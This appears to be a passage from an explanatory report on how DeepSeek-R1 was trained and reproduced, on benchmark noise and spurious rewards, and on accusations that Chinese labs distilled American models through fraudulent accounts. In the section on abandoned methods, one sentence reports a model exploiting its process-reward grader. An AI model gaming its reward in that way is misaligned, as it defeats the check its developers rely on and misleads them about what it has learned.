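R1-Zero already had nearly all of R1's mathematical ability. The later stages of training mainly made the model pleasant to use, and R1 scored lower than R1-Zero on a test of graduate-level science (71.5% against 75.8%).

### Methods the team abandoned

The team also tried two more complicated methods. One was a process reward model, which grades every step of the reasoning instead of just the final answer. OpenAI's researchers had published well-known work on this method, so it was a reasonable guess at how o1 worked. Guo and colleagues found it hard to define a step and to judge whether one was correct. A model trained this way also learned to exploit the grader.

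The other was Monte Carlo tree search, which DeepMind's AlphaGo used to choose moves in the game of Go. The program splits an answer into parts, explores different continuations and uses a second model to estimate which are promising. But there are vastly more ways to continue a text than a game of Go. When the team limited the number of continuations, the search got stuck on mediocre answers. The team also could not train the second model well enough to guide the search.

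Guo and colleagues stress that their failures don't prove that either method is useless, but a rival who read about them in January 2025 could skip months of work. If o1 did not use these methods either, OpenAI could have spared DeepSeek the failed attempts by saying so, but outsiders could not tell whether o1 used them.

Even the simple method needed careful choices. GRPO stops pushing up a token's probability once it has risen by a certain factor in one round. PPO's usual limit is a factor of 1.2, but the team allowed a factor of 11 when training R1. Guo and colleagues warn that a low limit makes the program ignore many tokens, while a high one can make training unstable. Team member Zhibin Gou proposed the larger limit, which is easy to write down but required someone to suspect that the usual value was wrong.

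### Additions in the peer-reviewed version

*Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper in September 2025. The expanded text gives the cost of training, again at $2 per chip-hour:

| Part of R1's training | H800 chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

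This total is about 5% of what V3 cost. It excludes V3 itself and the earlier experiments, which included trials of a 30-billion-parameter model on older A100s. The two main runs used 512 chips for about 198 and 80 hours, so together they took less than 12 of the 130 days.

Other additions address likely reviewer questions, such as whether R1 had memorised the tests. The team removed training text that shared ten-word sequences with test questions, including about six million documents in mathematics alone, but concedes that paraphrased questions could have slipped through. It also tested R1 on the 2025 AIME, which took place after R1's release. R1 solved 75% of the problems, compared with 80% for o1.

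V3 may already have learned to reason from OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues say V3's pretraining text came from ordinary web pages and e-books, but some of the pages contained a "significant number" of answers written by OpenAI's models. They say they did not include these on purpose.

They also applied the R1-Zero method to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model that Alibaba released in August 2024, before o1 was public. Its pretraining text therefore could not have included output from the public o1, though it could have included answers from older OpenAI models. After R1-Zero training, the model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. This result qualifies the team's finding that small models fail, since a 7-billion-parameter model with enough mathematical training did improve.

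### How close R1 came to o1

The comparison depends on the version of o1. OpenAI published scores for o1-preview and for an unfinished o1 in September 2024, then released an improved o1 in December.

| Test | o1-preview | o1 in September | o1 in December | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 44.6% | 74.4% | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 85.5% | 94.8% | 96.4% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 73.3% | 77.3% | 75.7% | 71.5% |
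| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 1,258 | 1,673 | 2,061 | 2,029 |

R1 was far better than o1-preview at mathematics and about level with the December version of o1. Their scores on the 2024 AIME differed by about a tenth of a problem per 15-question exam. R1 was weaker than the December version on science, on editing code (53.3% against 61.7% on Aider) and especially on obscure facts (30.1% against 47.0% on SimpleQA). DeepSeek ran R1's tests itself but took the December scores in the table from OpenAI's reports, because o1 was hard to access from mainland China. The Codeforces ratings are only roughly comparable, since the companies simulated the contests differently.

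R1 appeared 34 days after the December version of o1, which it matched. That gap is a poor measure of how long DeepSeek needed to learn the method, because the December version improved on a model DeepSeek already knew about. Counting from OpenAI's announcement in September is better, though OpenAI must have had a working model some time before then.

### Who built R1

Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, traced the careers of the 223 researchers on DeepSeek's first five papers and identified the backgrounds of 201. According to the Hoover Institution's summary of the study, 171 of these were affiliated with Chinese institutions at the time. Just over 55% of the researchers with known affiliations had never had one outside China. Zegart and Johnston found that about a quarter had worked or studied in the United States,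 most of them for only one year.

The 31 researchers who appeared on all five papers were experienced. They averaged over 1,500 citations each, although a few famous names raised that figure and the median was about 700. In a June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution, which added the papers on two later DeepSeek models, Johnston and Zegart found that only ten of the 31 researchers on all seven papers had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions. The researchers who appeared on every paper therefore seem to have had more foreign experience than their colleagues.

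Their affiliations don't show what they learned abroad. A year at an American university is different from a year of training models at OpenAI, and the study was not designed to trace particular skills. It contains no evidence that DeepSeek depended on a group of former insiders, as Reka and Anthropic did, but it can't rule out that a few people brought important knowledge with them.

Guo and colleagues list 18 core contributors to R1 and say what each did. Junxiao Song, for example, proposed GRPO and introduced the rule-based rewards for mathematics. Peiyi Wang and Daya Guo showed that rewarding only final answers makes a model produce long reasoning. The people who had developed GRPO were on the team, so DeepSeek did not have to learn it from a paper.

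### Why DeepSeek was so fast

One explanation is that the method is simple and DeepSeek mainly needed to know that it worked. DeepSeek had GRPO seven months before OpenAI announced o1, and the graphs in that announcement gave it a reason to use the method on a much larger scale. Other companies were almost as quick. Alibaba's Qwen team released a preview of its reasoning model QwQ in late November 2024. In DeepSeek's tests, it scored 50.0% on AIME, slightly above o1-preview's published score. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, announced Kimi k1.5 on the same day as R1. Like DeepSeek, Moonshot claimed to match o1 and did not use tree search or process reward models. If doubt had been a large part of the obstacle, we would expect several companies to succeed within months of a demonstration, as they did.

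But all three companies already had strong models and experienced engineers, so their speed is also consistent with skill they developed in-house. V3's pretraining text ran up to July 2024, which suggests that DeepSeek was already preparing the model before OpenAI announced o1. If DeepSeek had started work on a base model only in September, it would have needed a cluster, training software and the experience of V2 before it could try anything like R1. The simple method would have been of little use in 2021 to EleutherAI's volunteers, whose largest model could hardly do three-digit addition.

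The third explanation is that DeepSeek learned from other companies' models. The OpenAI answers in V3's training text may have helped it solve problems step by step, but nobody can say by how much, because nobody has trained V3 without them. Those answers can't have included o1's reasoning, since the text predates o1. OpenAI later made the more serious accusation that DeepSeek had deliberately trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, a practice called distillation. Even if this is true, OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users, and the gain from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME came from a procedure that graded the model's own answers.

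I find the first two explanations more convincing together than either is alone.

DeepSeek had a model good enough for the method to work on because of its earlier practice. OpenAI's demonstration helps explain why DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot all succeeded within about four months. Some of that time went into methods that failed, and an experienced OpenAI engineer might have warned against them in a sentence.

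## Rebuilding DeepSeek-R1 from its published paper

DeepSeek released R1 without its training code or data. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) surveys outsiders' attempts to fill the gaps that spring, and notes that DeepSeek also did not release its settings for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The outsiders had a good paper from DeepSeek and a finished model to compare with, so their difficulties show what the paper left out.

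R1 was built on DeepSeek-V3, but none of the copies in the survey started from that model. Their main target was a side experiment in which DeepSeek had applied R1-Zero's method to Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter open-weight model from Alibaba. That run scored 47% on the 2024 AIME mathematics exam. Because anyone could download Qwen, the teams copying R1 skipped pretraining, by far the most expensive part of the work. Their results therefore test only whether outsiders could repeat the reinforcement learning.

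### The first copies

Small demonstrations appeared within days or weeks of R1's release. TinyZero applied PPO, the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies, to a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, and Mini-R1 applied GRPO to another version of the same model. Both rewarded correct answers and the right format, as DeepSeek had. They showed that the basic procedure worked, but models this small remain poor at hard mathematics after such training.

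Hugging Face started Open-R1 in January 2025 as a fully open reproduction of DeepSeek-R1. Its team collected 220,000 mathematics problems and used R1 to generate two to four solutions to each. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on these solutions scored 36.7% on AIME. DeepSeek's own model of that size, trained on 800,000 unpublished examples, scored 55.5%. The team found that training on a subset of 94,000 problems worked better than training on the full set, perhaps because the remaining problems were easier.

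Other groups soon built on Open-R1's data. For *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), from the Chinese company StepFun and Tsinghua University, took more than half of their 129,000 problems from Open-R1. They graded answers with Math-Verify, a free Hugging Face program that checks whether two mathematical answers are equivalent. They trained Qwen2.5-32B with plain PPO, and the resulting model scored 48.1% on AIME. They released their code, settings, data and parameters.

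Their success depended on the PPO setting λ, which had also mattered in DeepSeek's tests. It controls how far credit for a final answer reaches back through the text. At the usual 0.95, the credit shrinks by 5% with each token. A token 100 places from the end directly receives only 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6% of it, and reasoning answers can be thousands of tokens long. Setting λ to 1 keeps the credit from shrinking.

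Hu and colleagues say Open-Reasoner-Zero needed only a tenth of DeepSeek's training steps, but each of its steps used 8,192 answers. If DeepSeek's steps used 512, as they did for R1-Zero, Open-Reasoner-Zero learned from about 1.6 times as many answers in total, so its training may not have taken less computation.

The table lists results that Zhang and colleagues collected for models trained from Qwen2.5-32B.

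| Run | Published | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's R1-Zero method | January 2025 | 47.0% |
| VC-PPO | March 2025 | 48.8% |
| DAPO | March 2025 | 50.0% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | March 2025 | 48.1% |
| VAPO | April 2025 | 60.4% |

Several runs matched DeepSeek's experiment within about ten weeks. None came close to R1-Zero's score of 77.9%, but R1-Zero started from a far larger model.

### How DAPO got from 30% to 50%

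The most informative copy came from Tsinghua University and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *DAPO* that their first run with ordinary GRPO reached only 30% on AIME. Other groups had run into similar trouble, and the team suspected that DeepSeek's paper had omitted critical details. On 17 March, eight weeks after R1's release, the team published a set of changes that raised the score to 50%.

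The first problem was answers that ran too long. The program cut off any answer at a maximum length and by default penalized the model for it, so sound reasoning could earn a bad grade just by running out of space. Ignoring these answers during training raised the score by six points. The team later added a penalty that rises steadily from 0 at 16,384 tokens to 1 at 20,480. A correct answer normally earns 1, so one with 18,432 tokens, halfway through this range, earns 0.5.

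Another change concerned the clipping limit on how far a token's probability can move in one round. At the usual upper limit of 1.2, a token with a probability of 90% is hardly affected, but one with 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Since a model has to choose unlikely tokens to try a new approach, it soon stopped exploring, and its answers to some questions became nearly identical. Yu and colleagues call this entropy collapse. (Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over different tokens.)

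They raised the upper limit to 1.28 and left the lower one at 0.8. This small change compounds over successive rounds. At the fastest permitted rate, a token's probability takes 22 rounds to rise from 1% to 50% under the old limit and 16 under the new one.

GRPO also gave too little weight to the tokens in long answers. It averages the loss within each answer before averaging across answers, so each token in a 10,000-token answer counts a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token answer. Training therefore did too little to reinforce good long reasoning or to discourage long answers full of repetition and gibberish. The team instead gave every token in the batch equal weight, which added only one point to the score but made training more stable.

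The last change dealt with questions whose 16 answers are all right or all wrong, because the model learns nothing from them under GRPO. As the model improves, it gets all 16 answers right more often. If it solves a question 95% of the time, this will happen in 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 44% of attempts at 16 answers. Each batch then contains fewer useful questions, and the corrections become noisier. DAPO discards such questions and keeps generating answers until the batch is full of questions with mixed results. The extra generation added little to the total training time, because the model needed fewer steps.

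Yu and colleagues added the changes one at a time, and each row below includes all the changes above it:

| Training | Failure the change addresses | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | | 30% |
| Ignore answers that were cut off | Sound reasoning gets a bad grade | 36% |
| Raise the upper clipping limit | The model stops exploring | 38% |
| Add a gradual length penalty | Answers run too long | 41% |
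| Weight all tokens equally | Long, rambling answers get too little correction | 42% |
| Keep only questions with mixed results | Much of the batch teaches nothing | 50% |

The steps don't show how much each change is worth on its own. The last change added eight points on top of the others, but it might have added more or less if the team had tried it first. The final three-point lead over DeepSeek is small, less than one question on a 30-question exam. The team averaged its scores over 32 attempts at the exam, which reduces the effect of luck in testing but not in training. Luck is a much less likely explanation for the 20-point rise, though a team presenting a new method has little reason to get the best results from the old one.

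The team also had a language model rewrite the questions to have whole-number answers, because a grading program can easily misread an answer such as 11 − 2√6. For this answer, the new question describes the answer as k − m√n and asks for k + m + n, which is 19. The team published 17,000 of these problems along with its code.

### What DeepSeek had left out

A later edition of *DeepSeek-R1* gives many of the missing settings, including the clipping limit, which DeepSeek says "plays a crucial role". DeepSeek must have had this number in its code when it trained R1, so it was withheld knowledge rather than tacit know-how. With one more line in the January paper, DeepSeek could have warned other groups that the usual value was too low.

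The published settings can now be compared:

| Setting | R1's first reinforcement learning stage | DAPO | Open-Reasoner-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | GRPO | Modified GRPO | PPO |
| Upper clipping limit | 11 | 1.28 | 1.2 |
| Learning rate | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Answers per question | 16 | 16 | 64 |
| Answers per round | 8,192 | 8,192 | 8,192 |
| Updates per round | 16 | 16 | 1 |
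| Penalty for drifting from an earlier model | 0.001 | None | None |

The three teams handled the same difficulties differently. Open-Reasoner-Zero made only one update per round, so probabilities could not drift within a round and the clipping limit hardly mattered. DeepSeek kept a small penalty for drifting from an earlier version of the model, but replaced that version with the latest one every 400 steps. The other two teams dropped the penalty.

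Yu and colleagues kept the lower clipping limit because they expected that loosening it would drive some tokens' probabilities to zero, but DeepSeek seems to have effectively removed it. DeepSeek's formula applies the same setting in both directions, and at DeepSeek's value the lower limit is −9. A ratio of probabilities can't be negative, so the formula, taken literally, put no effective lower limit on R1's training. A team reproducing R1 therefore needed a combination of settings that worked together, but it didn't have to be DeepSeek's exact recipe.

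It is harder to tell whether DeepSeek knew about DAPO's other changes. The later edition does not mention discarding questions whose answers were all right or all wrong, and its formula treats each answer as a whole, so it is unclear how tokens were weighted. DeepSeek may never have had much trouble with cut-off answers, because it allowed 32,768 tokens, compared with DAPO's 20,480. It is also not certain that the 47% run on Qwen used the same settings as R1.

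Tacit know-how would mean suspecting the right setting before wasting runs on the wrong ones. Yu and colleagues describe some of the things they learned to watch, such as answer length and entropy. They also say that changes they had good reason to expect would help often did not, and that rewards on the training problems predicted test scores poorly. Practice seems useful here, and several members of the team had gained some from working on VC-PPO, an earlier study of why PPO fails on long reasoning. Even so, the missing details delayed this team by eight weeks at most.

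### Noisy exams and rewards for wrong answers

In early 2025, many smaller projects also claimed to have improved on DeepSeek's methods, but some of their gains disappeared when others checked them. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine small models 20 times each, changing only the random seed. On the smallest exams, the standard deviation of a model's scores could be 5 to 15 points. Running the same model on different computers changed its average AIME score by up to eight points.

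They then retested published models under uniform conditions, averaging ten runs on each AIME exam. The table shows some of the results, with standard deviations.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter model | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
| – after Open-RS2's training | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 |
| – after DeepScaleR's training | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.7 ± 3.8 | 8.7 ± 3.9 |
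| – after Oat-Zero's training | 28.0 ± 3.1 | 8.8 ± 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.3 ± 3.3 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| – after Open-Reasoner-Zero's training | 19.7 ± 2.9 | 15.7 ± 2.7 |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points, but the retest found no significant improvement. Oat-Zero improved on the 2024 exam but not on the 2025 one, which suggests overfitting to the older exam. Open-Reasoner-Zero's 7-billion-parameter model did well on both, scoring close to the 17.9% and 15.6% its developers had reported. Hochlehnert and colleagues concluded in April that the field still lacked a reliable recipe for this kind of training. They did not retest the 32-billion-parameter models, so their study is not evidence for or against DAPO's 50%.

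Another result cast doubt on the Qwen models themselves. Shao and colleagues found in 2025 that Qwen2.5-Math improved substantially even when its rewards were random or wrong, according to *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026). *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes three such rewards, none of which can teach a model correct mathematics. One is given by coin toss, another only for incorrect answers, and the third for matching an incorrect answer that the model itself often gives.

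The explanations differ. *Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes the unreliable results to contamination, arguing that the model had already seen test problems during pretraining, so almost any further training can bring out memorised answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* also explains the gains by memorised shortcuts. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) examines training problems that its authors believe Qwen had not seen. It finds that random rewards combined with clipping mainly change the model's entropy, without giving it useful information about which answers are right. Both effects may be real, since contamination concerns the test and the entropy change concerns the training.

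DAPO's main comparison holds up fairly well against these objections. The 30%, 47% and 50% runs all started from the same Qwen model, so any leaked problems could have helped all three. Open-Reasoner-Zero's largest model also scored 36% on the 2025 AIME, which took place after Qwen2.5's release. But anyone who had tested a new method only on Qwen2.5-Math could have published a useless trick without knowing it. By spring 2025 newcomers had plenty of written advice about reinforcement learning, but needed some skill to tell which of it was sound.

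### A formula for predicting long runs

Six months later, researchers at Meta and several universities tried to replace some of this judgement with measurement. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) call existing practice "more art than science". They used more than 400,000 Nvidia GB200 chip-hours to compare ways of training an 8-billion-parameter model, mostly on mathematics.

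They tested each model on 1,000 problems held back from training and fitted its share of correct answers to an S-shaped curve:

gain so far = (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

Here R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling the score approaches with unlimited training, and C is the compute used so far. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B controls how steeply it improves. If B is 2, close to the value for their best recipe, a run has made 80% of its possible gain at twice C_mid and 94% at four times C_mid.

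Separating the ceiling from the speed matters because a method can look better in a short trial and end up worse. Small batches, for example, improved the model faster at first but led to a lower ceiling. A team that picked its settings from short trials alone would have chosen small batches.

The researchers first tested individual changes for 3,500 to 4,000 chip-hours each, because some became unstable in longer runs. They combined the best into a recipe called ScaleRL, then removed one ingredient at a time in runs of 16,000 chip-hours. Nearly all the ingredients came from other groups. In the researchers' tests, ScaleRL reached a ceiling of 0.61, higher than the DeepSeek, DAPO and Mistral recipes and the one from the Chinese company MiniMax.

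One ingredient is another number-format fix, like those BLOOM's and GLM-130B's engineers had worked on. The software that generates answers and the software that updates the model calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, and reinforcement learning is very sensitive to the mismatch. MiniMax had reduced it by using 32-bit numbers in the model's last layer. In an early version of the recipe, this change alone raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Removing it from the finished recipe made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, but it still helped a larger one. The value of a trick therefore depends on the rest of the recipe, which DAPO's table could not show because it listed only successive changes.

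Several of DAPO's ideas remained useful in modified form. Like DAPO, ScaleRL leaves out questions where the model's attempts are all right or all wrong, but it doesn't replace them. It also permanently drops any question the model already solves at least 90% of the time. DAPO's clipping rule did worse than two newer alternatives in the early trials. In the full recipe, it reached a similar maximum performance, but more slowly.

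The forecasts were good over the range the researchers tested:

| Model | Compute used to fit the curve | Compute predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 8,000 chip-hours | 16,000 chip-hours |
| 8 billion parameters, larger batches | 50,000 chip-hours | 100,000 chip-hours |
| Llama-4 Scout, a larger mixture of experts | 16,000 chip-hours | 45,000 chip-hours |

In each case the later results closely followed the curve. When Khatri and colleagues repeated one run three times, the ceiling varied by about 0.02, so they could distinguish real differences from chance variation better than most earlier studies could.

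But these forecasts extend a run to only two or three times its length, and they apply to one model and one set of training problems. The researchers also had to leave out roughly the first 1,500 chip-hours to get a stable fit. A team can use the curve to decide whether to continue a run, but not to predict from a small trial how well a much larger model will perform. The curve predicts scores on problems like those in training, and the researchers do not establish how well those gains carry over to other tests.

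Two later papers, *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) and *Ring-Zero* (2026), extend this work. The first studies how best to spend the compute used to generate answers, and the second applies R1-Zero's approach to a trillion-parameter model. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* now presents the ScaleRL curve as a standard tool and lists model size as the most important choice. In the ScaleRL study, the larger model passed the smaller one's final score with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

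Few groups could have paid for the experiments that documented this know-how, though anyone can now read the results. The ScaleRL study used nearly three times as many chip-hours as the 147,000 DeepSeek reported for R1, and on faster chips.

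## Training on another model's outputs

A developer that cannot get reinforcement learning to work can instead collect answers from a model that already reasons well and fine-tune its own model on them. This method, called distillation, reproduces much of the original model's ability without the developer learning how the original was trained. When the second model appears a few months after the original, the short lag may show only that the original's answers were available.

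### How distillation works

Developers often distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. They can then use everything the large model computes, including the probability it gives to each possible next token. Customers who reach a model through its developer's online interface usually get only text, but text is enough for most purposes. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. The developer chooses questions that cover the skills it wants.
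2. It sends them to the stronger model (the teacher) and saves the answers, along with the reasoning if the teacher shows it.
3. It discards answers that are wrong or badly written.
4. It fine-tunes its own model (the student) to predict the teacher's answers token by token.

Developers also use stronger models to write practice tasks, clean training data and grade a student model's answers during reinforcement learning, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS.

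A model learns quickly from another model's worked answers because they contain much more information than a grade. The research group Epoch AI, which CNAS cites, estimates that R1's 800,000 fine-tuning examples contain 6.4 billion tokens, or about 8,000 per example, and the model learns something from each token. In reinforcement learning, it gets only a grade for an answer of similar length, and it learns nothing from a question it always fails. A teacher model's solution to that question immediately shows it an approach that works.

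Some abilities are hard to copy by training on another model's outputs. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*, an essay that otherwise stresses how well distillation works, gives the example of admitting ignorance. A student model trained on a teacher's refusals learns to refuse at a certain rate, but its knowledge has different gaps from the teacher's, so it can refuse the wrong questions. The student's developer also needs a good pretrained model and the chips and software to train it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that the result depends partly on how many outputs the developer can obtain and how much compute it has for training.

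### Reasoning models for a few hundred dollars

In January 2025 three groups fine-tuned versions of the same Alibaba model, Qwen2.5-32B, on other models' reasoning. NovaSky, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, trained Sky-T1 on 17,000 examples in 19 hours on eight H100s, for less than $450. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues used only 1,000 examples for *s1* (2025), and training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. DeepSeek used the 800,000 examples it had prepared for R1.

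| Student | Teacher | Examples | Teacher's AIME 2024 score | Student's AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky-T1 | Alibaba's QwQ | 17,000 | 50.0% | 43.3% |
| s1 | Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1,000 | 60.0% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model | R1 | 800,000 | 79.8% | 72.6% |

None of the students matched its teacher, though s1 reached 56.7% when the researchers made it think for longer. DeepSeek's result is the most informative because the company had also tried reinforcement learning on the same Qwen model and reached only 47.0%. Distillation therefore worked much better than reinforcement learning, which other groups spent that spring trying to get right. Guo and colleagues concluded that distillation is the cheaper way to make a small model reason, but that surpassing the best existing models may still require stronger pretrained models and more reinforcement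 learning.

Choosing the examples took some skill. The s1 team picked its 1,000 questions from 59,000 candidates for quality, difficulty and variety. Training on 1,000 random candidates gave a score of 36.7% on AIME 2024, and training on all 59,000 gave 53.3%, only slightly better than the selected 1,000. These comparisons are rough, since AIME 2024 has only 30 questions and results varied between testers. Before any extra training, the same version of Qwen scored 16.7% in NovaSky's tests and 26.7% in the s1 team's.

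The low prices exclude pretraining. Alibaba had trained Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens. For the 32-billion-parameter version, this required about 6 × (3.25 × 10¹⁰) × (1.8 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than DeepSeek-V3 required. NovaSky and the s1 team avoided the difficulties of reinforcement learning but depended on Alibaba's skill at pretraining.

All three teachers showed their reasoning, whereas OpenAI hid o1's. A later experiment by OpenAI suggests that hiding it gives only partial protection. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes training copies of the same pretrained student on either a teacher's exact reasoning or what users normally see, which includes the final answers and summaries of the reasoning. According to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), the student trained on the exact reasoning usually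 did better after fine-tuning. After further reinforcement learning, it did better only when it could use the most computing power tested, and worse when it had less. The experiment covered programming and defensive cybersecurity. If the result holds more widely, a follower that can do its own reinforcement learning loses fairly little when the leader hides its reasoning.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's accusations

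OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. It began raising the matter privately soon after R1's release, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). In a memo to the US House committee on competition with China on 12 February 2026, OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions and written code to collect American models' outputs for distillation, as quoted in The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*.

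Eleven days later, Anthropic said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, whom CNAS cites, estimates that these exchanges amounted to 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. The table divides his estimate in proportion to the number of exchanges.

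| Company | Exchanges | Approximate tokens | What Anthropic says it sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1.4–3.8 billion | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | 32–85 billion | Reasoning, tool use, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 120–325 billion | Coding and tool use |

CNAS argues that the total, even when divided among the three companies, is "orders of magnitude" larger than the 6.4 billion tokens used to fine-tune R1. MiniMax's share would be about 20 to 50 times as large as R1's fine-tuning data, but DeepSeek's would be smaller, unless its exchanges were much longer than the others'. Even a small collection can be useful, as s1 showed, and the number of tokens matters less if DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers. Anthropic did not say when DeepSeek's exchanges took place, so the exchanges are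 not evidence about how DeepSeek built R1.

Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from technical data about the accounts and, in some cases, from what other companies had observed, but it did not publish the underlying records. It also reports that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. This is consistent with gathering training data, though heavy users also switch to new models for ordinary reasons.

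In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of the "largest known distillation attack", which it dated to between 22 April and 5 June (Uren, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, 2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the company disrupted campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories between February and September. OpenAI said it had received 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. It attributed the core of the activity to people associated with Moonshot but was unsure whether one group was behind all of it (The Tribune, *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*). The users were trying to obtain the models' hidden reasoning and were "not necessarily successful" (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*).

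### The American government's advisory

The NSA, CISA and FBI made the strongest official claim in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, an advisory they issued together in September 2026. The agencies name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' work. They say DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1.

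At least eight of those 12 models, including GPT-5, came out after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in late September 2025, after the period the agencies describe. The agencies may mean the updated versions of V3 and R1 that DeepSeek released later in 2025. If so, most of the list has no bearing on how DeepSeek matched o1 within 130 days.

Some evidence comes from outside the American companies and government. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents. Reuters found that distillation had spread from research into industry, and that Chinese firms and universities had used OpenAI's models to make training data for Qwen and other systems. This shows that distillation is common in China, but not how much it contributed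 to any particular leading model.

Nobody outside the companies can measure how much distillation contributes. CNAS explains that an analyst would have to train the same model with and without the distilled data, and that outsiders have neither the model nor the data. Comparing finished models doesn't help much. Chinese models are closer to American ones in science and programming than in abstract puzzles, but this could result from distillation or from a decision to concentrate on commercially useful skills.

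Public experiments show that student models can approach their teachers' scores at low cost. Two American companies and three agencies allege, in some detail, that the named companies ran large covert campaigns. No public evidence shows how much any such campaigns improved the accused companies' models.

### Replies and possible sanctions

DeepSeek and its parent company did not immediately respond to Reuters about OpenAI's memo. DeepSeek had already denied, in the expanded R1 paper, that it deliberately added OpenAI's answers to V3's pretraining text. In July 2026, Moonshot denied that its Kimi K3 model was produced by distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models, according to Tom's Hardware.

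Chinese officials told their American counterparts that month that distillation is a standard technique. They were open to acting against distillation that amounted to intellectual property theft but made no firm commitment, according to The Straits Times. By September China was warning of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*).

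Distillation is not in itself illegal, and the American companies complain mainly of fraud and broken terms of service. On 22 April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill that would direct the government to identify and punish unauthorised distillation by foreign rivals. The White House science office issued a memo on the subject the next day. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that sanctions were possible. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging the government to pass the bill and pursue sanctions.

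Some people who work on open-weight models oppose strict rules. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that they worry treating distillation as theft could restrict models that companies developed independently.

### Patel's argument from fast followers

In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel uses distillation to argue that training tricks matter less than people think. He says models have not clearly become much better at learning from a given amount of data. In his view, they improve mainly because developers give them more and better data, including examples from hundreds of human experts for each skill. He counts reinforcement learning as a way of making data, since it uses compute to find good answers for the model to learn from.

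Patel cites Epoch's estimate that open models are only four months behind closed ones. A follower can get data from a leader's interface, but not the leader's hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), training tricks or small design improvements. He argues that if these drove most of the progress, catching up would be harder than it is.

The small experiments of January 2025 support part of this. Training Qwen on a thousand worked solutions improved its mathematics more than carefully tuned reinforcement learning did for many groups that spring.

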